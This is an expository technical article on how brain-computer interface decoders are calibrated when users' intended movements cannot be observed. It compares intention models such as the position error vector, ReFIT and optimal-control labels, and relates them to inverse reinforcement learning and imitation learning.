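# Inferring what a user intends when no ground-truth labels of intent exist

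## Why intention cannot be observed, and what stands in for it

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records activity from a person's brain, and a function called the decoder turns that activity into commands for a device such as a computer cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. Clinical trials of implanted interfaces enrol people who have lost movement or speech through a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The decoder has to suit the individual user, and researchers fit it from examples that each pair a stretch of neural activity with the movement or words the person intended at the time. Electrodes record the activity, but no instrument measures the intention, so researchers need a substitute for it.

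In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man paralysed by ALS who had electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. He used the interface at home for more than 3,800 hours, partly to steer a cursor, whose velocity a decoder updated every 10 milliseconds. During calibration, when the decoder was fitted to his neural activity, the software had the positions of the cursor and the on-screen target, but no record of the velocity he wanted. Card and colleagues used the vector from the cursor to the target in its place, or zero once the cursor touched the target, assuming he was then trying to hold still.

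The participant's own account would not have settled what he intended. The researchers first told him to attempt to move his right arm and hand as if he were using a mouse, but he later reported that he had stopped thinking about moving and relied on "intuition".

### From firing rates to a cursor velocity

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An electrode array is a small grid of needles in the cortex that picks up spikes from cells near each tip. Software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and the number of spikes in a short time window (a "bin", often 10 to 20 milliseconds) gives a firing rate for each electrode. Sorting the spikes by the neuron they came from is slow, and Tam, Wu and colleagues note in *Human motor decoding from neural signals* (2019) that many recent decoding studies skip it.

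These rates carry information about movement because many motor cortex cells fire more for some directions than for others. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) describes the original experiment. A monkey held a handle at a central light until one of eight surrounding lights came on, then moved the handle there for a reward. In about 75% of the motor cortex cells active during the movement, the firing rate varied in an orderly way with its direction. The curve is broad, and a cosine captures it well, according to *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* (2013). In the form that *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* (2023) gives, the firing rate for a movement in direction θ is

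f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

where b is the cell's average rate, θ_PD its preferred direction, and k the extra firing when the movement goes exactly that way. Take a cell with b = 20 spikes per second and k = 10. It fires at 30 for its preferred direction, at 10 for the opposite one, and at 20 for either of the two directions at right angles. A rate of 20 therefore leaves two candidates, and only a population of cells with different preferred directions can tell them apart.

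The cosine's fit is better established than its meaning. Similar tuning appears when monkeys push against a force without moving the arm, and this tuning shifts with the arm's posture. *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* (2013) reports a long debate over whether preferred directions are a basic property of motor cortex or a by-product of its control of muscles. A decoder needs only a dependable statistical relationship, but the debate is a reason for caution about the phrase "intended velocity". Researchers chose to decode that quantity, and the cells may not represent it as such.

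The cosine has a convenient consequence. Since cos(θ − θ_PD) = cos θ_PD cos θ + sin θ_PD sin θ, a cell's rate is a baseline plus a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical components of the movement. The relationship is linear, and a linear decoder is a natural way to reverse it. Suppose a calibration session yields T time bins from N electrodes. Put the firing rates, minus each electrode's average, into a matrix R with T rows and N columns, and the intended velocities into a matrix V with T rows and two columns. The decoder predicts velocities as RW, where W holds the weights, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

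W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀV

The term RᵀV measures how each electrode's rate varies with each component of velocity, and (RᵀR)⁻¹ corrects for electrodes whose rates rise and fall together. The decoder cannot be computed without values for V, and it will reproduce whatever values it is fitted to as closely as the recordings allow, whether or not they match what the person wanted.

Many interfaces use a Kalman filter instead. *Neural Decoding of Cursor Motion Using a Kalman Filter* (Wu, Black and colleagues, 2002) applied one to some 40 motor cortex neurons. The filter combines a model of how velocity changes over time with a model of how firing rates depend on velocity. At each step it predicts the new velocity from the old one, computes the firing rates expected at that velocity, and corrects the prediction in proportion to the mismatch with the recorded rates. The correction is smaller when the recordings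 are noisier. Tam and colleagues recommend the method for cases where the state of interest is hidden, as motor intention is. But researchers must estimate the two models before the filter can run, and for that they again need known velocities paired with firing rates.

### Why a monkey's arm supplies a label and a paralysed arm does not

With a healthy monkey, the matrix V is easy to fill. The animal reaches for targets, a sensor tracks its hand, and the measured velocities go into V. *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* (Merel, Carlson and colleagues, 2016) points out that even this assumes that overt movement reflects intention. The assumption is mild, because motor cortex helps drive the arm. The path of the hand therefore preserves much of what the animal was trying to do from moment to moment, including when it started, where it hesitated and how it corrected itself.

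A paralysed arm stays still or moves too little to be useful, whatever its owner intends. People can say which target they were trying to reach, but they cannot report their intended velocity fifty times a second.

Calibration usually begins in open loop, where the cursor moves to a series of targets by itself while the user imagines moving it. In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015) describe the label for this task, a vector pointing from the cursor to the target at each moment. A recent protocol, in Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, starts with 40 such trials and uses the automatic cursor's velocity as the label. Both labels describe what the user was supposed to imagine, so they stay the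 same even if the user's attention wanders or the imagined movement runs ahead of the cursor. Tam and colleagues mention another weakness of open-loop data. Users don't see the result of their own neural activity, and once they do, they may change what they imagine, and so change the activity the decoder relies on.

Researchers therefore move on to closed-loop control, where the user's own neural activity drives the cursor and the user sees the result. In the second stage of Gontier and colleagues' protocol, another 40 trials, the software damped movement perpendicular to the ideal direction, so the cursor could travel only along a line to the target. They fitted the final decoder to data from this stage. Labels are harder to justify here because the cursor's movement is now the decoder's output. If a user tries to move right but a faulty decoder sends the cursor left, the recorded movement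 is leftward, and refitting on it would build the fault into the next decoder. The label therefore can't be the cursor's recorded velocity. Gontier and colleagues instead define motor intent as the target's position minus the cursor's position, the position error vector, which they call a heuristic proxy. ReFIT, an influential earlier method, rotates the recorded velocities towards the target for the same reason.

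An intention model is a rule that gives the movement the user is assumed to want for any cursor and target. Merel and colleagues call it an "intention-oracle" and distinguish it from the decoder. The oracle uses the target's position, which the decoder cannot do because in daily life it has only the neural activity and the cursor's current state. Training brings the decoder's output close to the oracle's. Merel and colleagues call the distance between the two a surrogate, because the distance from the user's true intention remains unknown. A small distance from the oracle also doesn't guarantee good control. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (2019) reviews evidence that the decoder that predicts calibration data best is not always the one a person performs best with.

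The relationship between neural activity and intention can change within minutes, hours or days, as Jarosiewicz and colleagues report. Researchers call this change drift. A rough label might be tolerable if one calibration lasted for years, but drift means that the decoder has to be recalibrated, i.e. refitted, with fresh labels. Repeating the calibration task supplies them but interrupts whatever the user was doing. Ordinary typing or browsing would supply far more data, but those data lack even a known target, because nobody has told the user where to go.

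### Reward functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who try to infer what people want from what they do face a related problem. They describe a person's wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The decision maker tries to maximise the expected total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. For most things people care about, the reward function is harder to write down than it is for chess.

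A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. An intention model is a policy that researchers ascribe to the user, and it can be derived from a reward function. Merel and colleagues note that if the objective is a small squared distance between cursor and target, the best velocities point at the target, though their size depends on further assumptions. An ideal user would therefore choose the straight path to the target under one particular account of what the user wants.

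Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for a good policy by trial and error. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The same behaviour can fit more than one reward function. A driver who takes the longer road may dislike hills or may enjoy the view, and the trip alone is not enough to tell which. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one answer.

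Besides ambiguity, there is the difficulty that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write that a complete account of that relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most algorithms use a much simpler model, which assumes that people act optimally or, as in Boltzmann rationality, optimally with some noise.

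### Which quantity is given and which is assumed

An intention model is also a behavioural model. Both fields make the same kind of assumption about how intentions relate to behaviour, but intention modelling uses it to infer intentions from behaviour, while behavioural modelling uses it to predict behaviour from intentions. An interface in everyday use has to do both.

| Situation | What researchers have | What is missing | What the behavioural model does |
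|---|---|---|---|
| BCI with instructed targets | Goal, cursor position, neural activity | The intended movement | Leads from goal to action |
| IRL | Situations and actions | The goal, as a reward function | Leads from action back to goal |
| BCI in free use | Cursor path, neural activity, sometimes clicks | The goal and the intended movement | Both |

Write x for the situation (here the position of the cursor), g for the goal and a for the intended action. A behavioural model is then a probability P(a | x, g): how likely a person with goal g is to intend a in situation x. With an instructed target, x and g are available and researchers read a off the model. The position error vector is the extreme case, in which all the probability falls on the single action g − x. In IRL, x and a are available, and Bayes' rule turns the model round:

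P(g | x, a) ∝ P(a | x, g) P(g)

where P(g) expresses which goals were likely to begin with. In free use the decoded movement of the cursor offers only a noisy hint of a. Researchers can use that hint to infer g, much as in IRL, and then use the inferred g to write down a cleaner a, as they would with an instructed target. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, do this and call the results pseudo-labels, i.e. training labels that an algorithm has inferred. An assumption about how people steer enters such a procedure twice, once to find the target and once to label the path towards it.

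How much a wrong assumption matters depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to imitate behaviour, where the inferred preferences can be false as long as the imitation improves, from using it to learn what someone wants, where they must be true. Training a cursor decoder is closer to imitation, because labels that are somewhat wrong at every moment can still produce a cursor that goes where the user wants, and the user will notice if it doesn't. In preference inference, the estimated reward function is the intended result, so an error in the behavioural model becomes an error in that result.

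The available substitutes for a label differ in what they reveal about the goal, the action or both:

- **Instruction:** the screen shows a cursor to follow or a sentence to say, and researchers assume that the user complies.
- **Assumed path:** given a target, the intended movement at each moment points from the cursor towards it.
- **Later selection:** the key that the user eventually clicks becomes, in retrospect, the target of the movement before the click, as in the typing study by Jarosiewicz and colleagues.
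- **Task or language structure:** knowledge of how cursors approach targets, or of which words tend to follow one another, narrows down what a noisy decoder output could have meant.
- **User confirmation:** the user marks a decoded sentence as correct, and the sentence becomes a label for the activity that produced it, as in the home system of Card and colleagues.
- **Error signals:** motor cortex activity differs when the cursor is moving away from its target, and Gontier and colleagues trained a detector for this difference, though they needed known targets to do so.

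## Labelling each moment when the target is known

When the task supplies the target, researchers usually calibrate a decoder in four steps:

1. They fit a first decoder to open-loop data.
2. The user steers the cursor to targets with this decoder, and the software stores the neural activity, cursor position, decoded velocity and target for every time bin.
3. The researchers apply the intention model to each stored bin, which gives one label per bin.
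4. They fit a second decoder to these labels, and the user carries on with that one.

### A first decoder without arm movement

The first decoder only has to be good enough for the user to reach some targets in step 2. In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) normally fitted it to a monkey's real reaches, which a paralysed person cannot supply. So in six sessions with two monkeys, they restrained both of the animal's arms and played back 500 trials that one of the monkeys had earlier performed by hand, which meant the other monkey watched movements it had never made. They rewarded the animal whenever the recorded cursor reached its target and stayed there, to keep it attentive. After steps 2 to 4, the monkeys acquired 94 to 98% of targets, with about the same throughput (a measure that combines speed with target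 difficulty) as when calibration had started from real reaches. Rough labels at the start therefore did little lasting harm, at least in animals that had already learned the task with their arms.

The same laboratory tried the method with two people with ALS (Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues, 2015, *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*). One participant, T6, could still move her fingers well enough to steer with a touchpad, and the researchers used those movements as labels. The other, T7, could cover only three to six millimetres of the touchpad, which produced poor data. For him the researchers went back to a cursor that moved straight to the target by itself while he attempted finger movements, because an assumption about his intention turned out to be a better guide than his weak residual movement.

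An earlier human trial kept an automatic cursor on the screen during the second round of calibration as well as the first, alongside the cursor that the participant controlled. The participant tried to make the controlled cursor follow the automatic one, whose velocity served as the label. If both cursors are moving straight up but the controlled one has strayed to the left, a participant who notices will want to move up and to the right, but the label still points straight up. To capture such corrections, the label has to depend on the controlled cursor's position.

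### Rules that point at the target

Here, x is the cursor's position, g is the target's position, v is the velocity that the first decoder produced, and a is the label, or intended velocity. Suppose that at one time step the cursor is at (100, 50), the target is at (400, 450), and the decoder is moving the cursor to the right at 200 pixels per second, so v = (200, 0). The target is up and to the right. Either the user wanted to move right by mistake, or the decoder got the user's intended direction wrong. All the rules below assume the decoder was wrong.

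The position error vector is the simplest of them:

a = g − x = (300, 400)

The vector's length is 500 pixels, which is the distance to the target. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has length 1.

Gilja and colleagues' 2012 method is called ReFIT, short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained" Kalman filter. It keeps the speed that the decoder produced and changes only the direction:

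a = ‖v‖ (g − x) / ‖g − x‖ while the cursor is off the target, and a = 0 while it is on the target

The decoded speed is 200, so the label is 200 × (0.6, 0.8) = (120, 160). The rule rotated the decoded velocity by 53 degrees without changing its length.

The researchers expected a monkey to want the straight path because monkeys move their arms in roughly straight lines to a target, and because a straight line is a good way to earn a reward quickly. The reason for the zero is that the task required the cursor to stay on the target for 500 milliseconds, and the best way to do that is to keep still. Both arguments are based on what a sensible user would do in this task, not on a measurement of what the monkeys wanted.

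Gilja and colleagues contrast ReFIT with an earlier adaptive decoder that took its labels from a smoothed version of its own output, without using targets. In one monkey, the earlier decoder slowed the decline in performance over 29 days but never performed better than it had at the start. They suggest that such labels carry over the errors of the first fit.

The rules differ most near the target. Suppose the cursor has reached (397, 446), five pixels from the target's centre, and is still moving to the right at 200 pixels per second.

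| Rule | Label at (100, 50) | Label at (397, 446), on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Position error vector | (300, 400) | (3, 4) |
| Unit vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ReFIT | (120, 160) | (0, 0) |

The position error vector shrinks smoothly as the cursor approaches the target, so using it as the label assumes that people slow down in proportion to the remaining distance. A unit vector stays the same length at every distance and reverses abruptly when the cursor crosses the centre, so it needs a separate rule for stopping. ReFIT assumes that the user intends to stop at the target's edge, and that until then they wanted exactly the speed the cursor had.

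### Labels from a model of how people steer

That last assumption is awkward early in calibration, when the decoder is at its worst. If a faulty decoder let the cursor creep along at 20 pixels per second, ReFIT's label in the example would be (12, 16), even if the user was trying to cross the screen as fast as possible. Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, make this criticism and derive both direction and speed from an explicit goal. They treat the brain as a controller that sees the cursor and chooses each command u so as to minimise a cost:

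J = Σ ‖x_t − g‖² + w_v ‖v_t‖² + w_r ‖u_t‖²

The sum runs over all future time steps. Its three terms penalise distance from the target, speed (because the user has to stop there) and effort, and the weights w_v and w_r set their relative importance. Researchers also have to specify how a command changes the cursor's velocity and how velocity changes its position. If these relationships are linear, standard control theory gives the best command as a fixed matrix L times the difference between the current state and the desired one:

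u_t = −L (s_t − s*)

Here s_t contains the cursor's current position and velocity, and s* contains the target position and a velocity of zero. The solution is a feedback rule because it gives a new best command wherever the cursor is, even when the decoder has sent it off course.

Shanechi and colleagues tried two versions in a monkey. In one, velocity could change only gradually, as it had when the monkey used its arm, so a cursor moving the wrong way would turn towards the target over several steps. In the other, a command set the intended velocity at once. The second version has a simple solution when w_v is zero, as it was in their experiment:

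a = k (g − x − vΔ)

where Δ is the length of a time step and k is a positive constant that gets smaller as the penalty on effort grows. The term vΔ allows for the distance the cursor will travel before the new command takes effect. Their time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, in which the cursor of the worked example moves one pixel, so the label is k(299, 400). Optimal control has thus led back to the position error vector, almost exactly, multiplied by a constant. The position error vector therefore has a better justification than its simplicity suggests: it is close to what an ideal controller would do if it cared about distance and effort and could change velocity at will.

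Over 18 sessions, the decoder trained with the instantaneous version gave 21% more successful trials per minute and 15% shorter reach times than the one trained with gradual turning. The gradual version, which was fitted to the monkey's natural movements, was therefore the worse intention model. A cursor has no mass, and the monkey may have steered it accordingly.

*Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* uses a more flexible description, the piecewise-linear model, whose parameters researchers fit to each user's recorded cursor movements instead of deriving them from a cost. The command is the sum of a push towards the target and a brake against the current movement:

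a = f_targ(‖g − x̂‖) · (g − x̂)/‖g − x̂‖ + f_vel(‖v̂‖) · v̂/‖v̂‖

The function f_targ gives the strength of the push at each distance, and f_vel, which is negative, gives the strength of the brake at each speed. Both are made of straight segments, so the push can grow with distance near the target and level off further away. The hats on x and v mark the user's estimates of the cursor's position and velocity. The user has to estimate these because what people see is slightly out of date.

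With an illustrative push of 1 and a brake of −0.2, the label in the worked step is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0.8), which points about 10 degrees above the line to the target. The user is steering partly against the unwanted rightward movement. Unlike the rules in the table, this model lets the intended direction differ from the straight line to the target.

### Which cursor position the user aims from

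Because of visual delay, users may aim from the last position they saw, in which case the label should start there instead of at the cursor's current position. In the worked step, a cursor that has been moving right at 200 pixels per second was at (80, 50) a tenth of a second earlier, and aiming from that point would change the direction by less than 2 degrees. The effect can be much larger close to the target. At the same velocity, a cursor 10 pixels past the centre was 10 pixels short of it a tenth of a second earlier, so the two starting points would give labels in opposite directions.

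*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* tests this with two monkeys that controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. A new target took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded neurons in one monkey and 133 in the other. The researchers then looked for the cursor position from which the monkeys' commands pointed most accurately at the target. It was close to the current position, whereas it would have been the position 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier if the monkeys had relied on the latest image alone. The monkeys were evidently predicting the cursor's current position, and x̂ in the piecewise-linear model represents this prediction. The finding also supports using the current position in the simpler rules.

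### How much better control became

In the main 2012 experiment, Gilja and colleagues compared three ways of moving a cursor: the monkey's arm, ReFIT and an ordinary Kalman filter that decoded velocity. Two monkeys moved the cursor between a central target and eight surrounding ones, each making at least 545 movements with each method. Measured by time to target, ReFIT performed 75 to 85% as well as the arm and at least twice as well as the ordinary filter. In one representative run of sixteen movements, the arm took 15.3 seconds, ReFIT 16.9 and the ordinary filter 32.2. With five seconds allowed per target, success rates were above 99% for ReFIT and 95% for the ordinary filter.

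In a harder test, targets could appear anywhere on the screen and the monkeys had two seconds to reach each one. One monkey kept going for over 90 minutes with ReFIT and succeeded on more than 98% of trials. It took 710 milliseconds on average, compared with 519 using its arm. Under the same conditions, the ordinary filter's success rate fell below 40%, and the researchers could not get the monkeys to continue for more than half an hour. ReFIT also performed consistently on 280 days spread over more than two years, but the researchers fitted a new decoder each day, so this is evidence that the calibration procedure is reliable rather than that any one decoder would keep working.

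Most of the difference between the two filters came from stopping. The ordinary filter's cursor took only a little longer to first touch the target, but it often overshot and had to come back, sometimes more than once. The ReFIT rule addresses this by giving the decoder examples of neural activity during holding, labelled with a velocity of zero. The researchers found that adding these zeros to the training data improved control even when the filter was unchanged.

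Gilja and colleagues report that the doubling came partly from the new labels and partly from a change to ReFIT's filter. Motor cortex activity varies with the cursor's position as well as with the intended velocity. Suppose a neuron fires three extra spikes per second whenever the cursor is near the right edge of the screen. A filter that models only velocity will decode the extra spikes as an intention to move right, and push the cursor further towards the edge. ReFIT's filter uses the cursor's position to predict its effect on firing, subtracts that effect, and decodes velocity from the rest.

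*Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* (2014) tests variants of ReFIT in two monkeys to separate the effect of the labels from that of the method's other parts. When all the variants used the two-stage procedure, relabelling the training data raised the rate of target acquisition by 37% in one monkey and 59% in the other. Neural activity was more closely related to movement in the relabelled data, and the electrodes' tuning changed less between calibration and use, which suggests that the monkeys had less adapting to do. With intention estimation, one stage of training worked about as well as two. A large part of ReFIT's advantage therefore came from its assumption about intention.

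Two further studies show that the method carries over to other users and movements. In the trial with people, Gilja and colleagues alternated ReFIT with the ordinary filter without telling the two participants which was running. The participants reached targets significantly faster on average with ReFIT. T7 also changed direction less often. T6 did not, but she rated ReFIT as easier to control and said that in the harder blocks she had needed mental tricks, such as picturing a "ruler between the cursor and target". Her remark gives the straight-path assumption some support, although she was describing how she coped with poor control and may not have needed a ruler when control was good.

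*Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* (Vaskov, Irwin and colleagues, 2018) applied ReFIT to finger movements in two monkeys. Each finger group could only bend or straighten, so turning a velocity towards the target meant either keeping its sign or reversing it. Together with the other parts of ReFIT, this crude correction raised the bit rate by 31.0% and 35.2% over a standard Kalman filter.

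These comparisons tested an intention model against recorded or decoded velocities, or ReFIT as a whole against an older filter. Shanechi and colleagues instead compared two intention models, using their instantaneous optimal-control labels on 12 days and the ReFIT rule on another 12, while keeping the rest of the decoder the same. The optimal-control labels gave 26% more successful trials per minute and 24% shorter reach times, with no significant change in accuracy or in how straight the movements were. They concluded that their model came closer to the monkey's strategy. But the result comes from one animal, and the cursor's top speed was also 6% higher with their labels. We would also expect faster reaches along equally straight paths if the two kinds of label pointed in much the same directions and the optimal-control labels simply made the decoder faster.

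### Why different labels give nearly the same decoder

Two properties of a decoder affect how a cursor handles, whatever the quality of its directions. Gain is the speed the cursor gets from a given strength of neural activity. Smoothing is how much of the previous velocity carries over into the next. With u_t for the decoder's raw output, β for gain and α for smoothing, a simple form is

v_t = α v_{t−1} + (1 − α) β u_t

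With α = 0.95, a new command supplies only a twentieth of the velocity at each step, so the cursor moves steadily but responds slowly.

The worked step shows how label length affects gain. The position error vector (300, 400) is 2.5 times as long as the ReFIT label (120, 160). If that ratio held in every time bin, the matrix of labels V would be 2.5 times as large, and so would the least-squares solution W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀV. Neural activity that had moved the cursor at 200 pixels per second would now move it at 500, in the same direction. With unit vectors as labels, the same activity would move the cursor at one pixel per second, so the output would need to be multiplied by a suitable speed to be useful.

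In real data the ratio changes from bin to bin, because one label shrinks with distance while another follows the decoded speed. The decoders still come out nearly proportional, and the algebra shows why. Let d_t be the unit vector from cursor to target, and suppose that the neural activity is r_t = s_t E d_t plus noise, where E holds the electrodes' tuning and s_t is the strength of the user's effort. Each rule in the table gives a label c_t d_t, with a length c_t that depends on the rule. Then

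RᵀV ≈ E Σ s_t c_t d_t d_tᵀ ≈ (½ Σ s_t c_t) E

The last step holds if the movements cover all directions evenly and the lengths do not depend on direction. It fails, for example, if all the targets lie on one side of the screen. The choice of rule affects only the number in brackets, because the remaining term, (RᵀR)⁻¹, contains no labels. Two rules therefore give decoders that differ only in gain, a constant factor. The argument also assumes that the labels point in the right direction.

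With a Kalman filter, the choice of labels also affects smoothing. When researchers use the labels to estimate the filter's model of how velocity changes, slowly changing labels make the filter rely more on its previous estimate. Position error vectors change slowly because the cursor moves only a little per step, while ReFIT labels change with every fluctuation in decoded speed and drop to zero at the target's edge.

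*Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* came from a group that had earlier compared optimal control, the piecewise-linear model, ReFIT and simpler heuristics on data from people in the BrainGate2 clinical trial. The decoded velocities differed by less than 5% in angular error and in how speed varied with distance from the target, but average gain and smoothing differed by more than 50%. A naive comparison showed large differences in performance, which almost disappeared when the researchers gave the decoders the same gain and smoothing. The position error vector did about as well as the more elaborate models.

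This fits with the 37% and 59% improvements in monkeys, which came from comparing labels that use the target with labels that do not. Raw decoded velocities can point the wrong way, as (200, 0) does in the example. The BrainGate2 comparison was between rules that all use the target, so their labels point in the same direction or nearly so. Pointing the label towards the target matters much more than getting its length right, provided someone sets the gain properly afterwards.

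The finding weakens the case for any particular intention model as an account of what users want. Shanechi and colleagues' 26% could come from a more suitable gain as easily as from a truer model. Their comparison of gradual and instantaneous control could count against the gain explanation, since performance differed by 21% although top speeds did not differ significantly. But top speed is only a rough measure of gain and doesn't measure smoothing, which would be expected to differ between those two models. Gilja and colleagues listed gain and smoothing among the factors their human study had left unexplored.

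### Choosing the gain separately

A labelling rule can't determine the best gain, because that depends on the task. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* analyses data in which a higher gain brought the cursor to the target sooner but made it harder to settle there, so total movement time was shortest at an intermediate gain. More smoothing had the opposite effects. Small targets therefore need low gain and high smoothing, while large targets need high gain and low smoothing.

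A simulation in the same study shows that the problem would remain even if intentions were observable. The simulated user's neural activity encoded the position error vector exactly, apart from noise, and the researchers calibrated a Kalman filter with the ReFIT rule. For small targets, the gain was too high and the cursor circled the target, while for large targets the cursor was needlessly slow. Repeated refitting did not lead to the best values either. The researchers then used the encoded signal itself as the label, which made the labels perfect by construction, and got similar results. Least squares finds the decoder that best reproduces the labels, and the labels contain no information about the target's size or how much a circling cursor hinders the user.

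The researchers solved this by using the piecewise-linear model as a simulated user and trying out gains on it. They fitted the model to one block of four to five minutes from a session and predicted performance in that session's other blocks, which had different settings. Across 134 blocks from three participants, the predictions accounted for more than 70% of the variance in each of four measures, including movement time and the straightness of the path. In about two minutes, an ordinary computer could simulate 250 movements for each of 4,000 combinations of settings, far more than anyone could ask a participant to try.

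Successful predictions under new settings are better evidence about how people steer than a good fit to the calibration data, whose labels come from the model itself. But they test the whole model, including its noise and delay, and do not show that the model's command equals the user's intention at every moment.

Even the best constant gain is a compromise, because a linear decoder has noise that persists when the user tries to stop. Reducing the gain far enough to hold the cursor on a small target makes long movements slow. The researchers used the simulated user to design a curve that raises high decoded speeds and keeps low ones low. For one participant it took the form

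output speed = (decoded speed)^p

with the exponent p chosen by simulation. Both participants who tried such a curve reached targets faster than with an optimised linear decoder and could still stop as precisely. The intended direction came from the same kind of label as before, and only the conversion from decoded speed to cursor speed had changed.

### What researchers use now

ReFIT remained in use in human trials for some years. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, two of the three participants used it, while the third used a decoder that the researchers updated cumulatively with closed-loop data. The researchers used both decoders to show that success with the tablet did not depend on a particular one.

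The 2026 studies that state their intention model favour the position error vector. Card and colleagues also set the label to zero on the target, as ReFIT does. Gontier and colleagues cite the BrainGate2 comparison to support the view that the choice of intention model does not affect decoding accuracy. They describe the position error vector as a linear approximation of the user's feedback rule, and the optimal-control derivation reaches the same result. They measured how well neural activity reflected this intent by correlating the labels with a reconstruction from the recordings. Multiplying the length of every label by 2.5 leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation can show that a decoder has the directions right even when its gain is wrong for the task.

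## Refitting the decoder while the user controls it

ReFIT refits the decoder once, after a single block of closed-loop control. In closed-loop decoder adaptation, the software refits it repeatedly while the user steers. The labels come from the same rules as before, but each version of the decoder affects the data used to fit the next.

### Why open-loop data are not enough

Open-loop data contain no examples of the cursor overshooting, straying sideways or failing to stop, but a user with a mediocre decoder spends much of the time in these situations. The decoder in use determines which situations the user encounters, so the only way to sample them fairly is to let the user control the cursor.

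This would matter less if neural activity depended on intended velocity in the same way in every context. *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia* (Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues, 2013) tested this with two people whose arms and legs were paralysed. They moved a cursor from the centre of the screen to surrounding targets and back, switching between decoders fitted to open-loop and closed-loop data. Researchers often collect closed-loop data closer to the test and may have more of it, which makes such comparisons unfair. This study matched the amount of data and the elapsed time, and the closed-loop decoder still gave better control. Its model of how firing depends on direction was also more accurate and showed stronger tuning. Adding newer closed-loop data improved control further. Results from two participants are enough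 to show that context matters, but not how much it would matter for other people.

It is less clear why tuning changes. In monkeys, many neurons' preferred directions shift when the animal goes from moving its arm to controlling a cursor through an interface. *Neuroplasticity of the Sensorimotor Cortex during Learning* (2011) suggests that this may happen because the arm stays still while the cursor moves, so what the animal feels from its arm no longer matches what it sees. It cites as support a study in which passively moving the arm improved control. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a paralysed person, whose arm doesn't move in open loop either. For that person, the more obvious difference is that the cursor now sometimes moves incorrectly and the user reacts to the errors.

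Open-loop data can also mislead researchers choosing between decoders. Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2010) compared nine decoders in *Comparison of brain-computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*. In offline reconstruction, performance depended strongly on whether a decoder assumed that the neurons' preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle. When they are not, a decoder that makes this assumption produces movement biased towards some directions. Once the subjects were in control, they compensated for the bias, and the decoders' performance then differed mainly because of how they smoothed the movement.

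### Calibration as imitation learning

Merel and colleagues showed that closed-loop calibration is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner is trained to choose what an expert would choose in each situation. A learner that has only watched the expert tends to fail, because its own small errors take it into situations the expert never got into. An algorithm named DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by letting the learner act and recording what the expert would have done in the situations the learner reaches. Here the learner is the decoder and the expert is the intention model. One reach goes as follows:

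1. The software picks a target g.
2. In each time bin it records the neural activity n and the cursor position x.
3. It works out the command o that the intention model gives for x and g.
4. It moves the cursor by a blend of o and the decoder's own output d, namely βo + (1 − β)d, where β lies between 0 and 1.
5. It stores n, x and o.
6. When the reach ends, it adds the stored data to those from earlier reaches and updates the decoder.

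In the earlier example, the decoder's output was (200, 0) and the ReFIT label was (120, 160). With β = 0.5, the cursor moves at (160, 80), about halfway in direction between the two. The stored label is still (120, 160), because the help changes the cursor's movement but not the assumption about what the user wanted.

The original DAgger chooses at random between the expert's action and the learner's, whereas interfaces usually take a weighted sum of the two. If the expert's weight β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, this gives the familiar protocol of an open-loop block followed by unaided control. ReFIT is the special case with one closed-loop update.

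The decoder could instead use reinforcement learning, learning from whether the cursor reached the target. A two-second reach would then provide one piece of information, while an intention model would provide a hundred labels, one for each 20-millisecond bin. Merel and colleagues therefore expect much faster learning from the labels. They recommend combining the two methods when the intention model is poor, because success at the task is a check that doesn't depend on the model.

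### How much help to give at first

Blending, known as assisted decoding, makes an early decoder less frustrating to use and keeps the cursor in the parts of the screen that matter for the task. Sessions in the BrainGate2 trial commonly included an open-loop block and several assisted closed-loop blocks before the researchers held the decoder fixed and removed the assistance.

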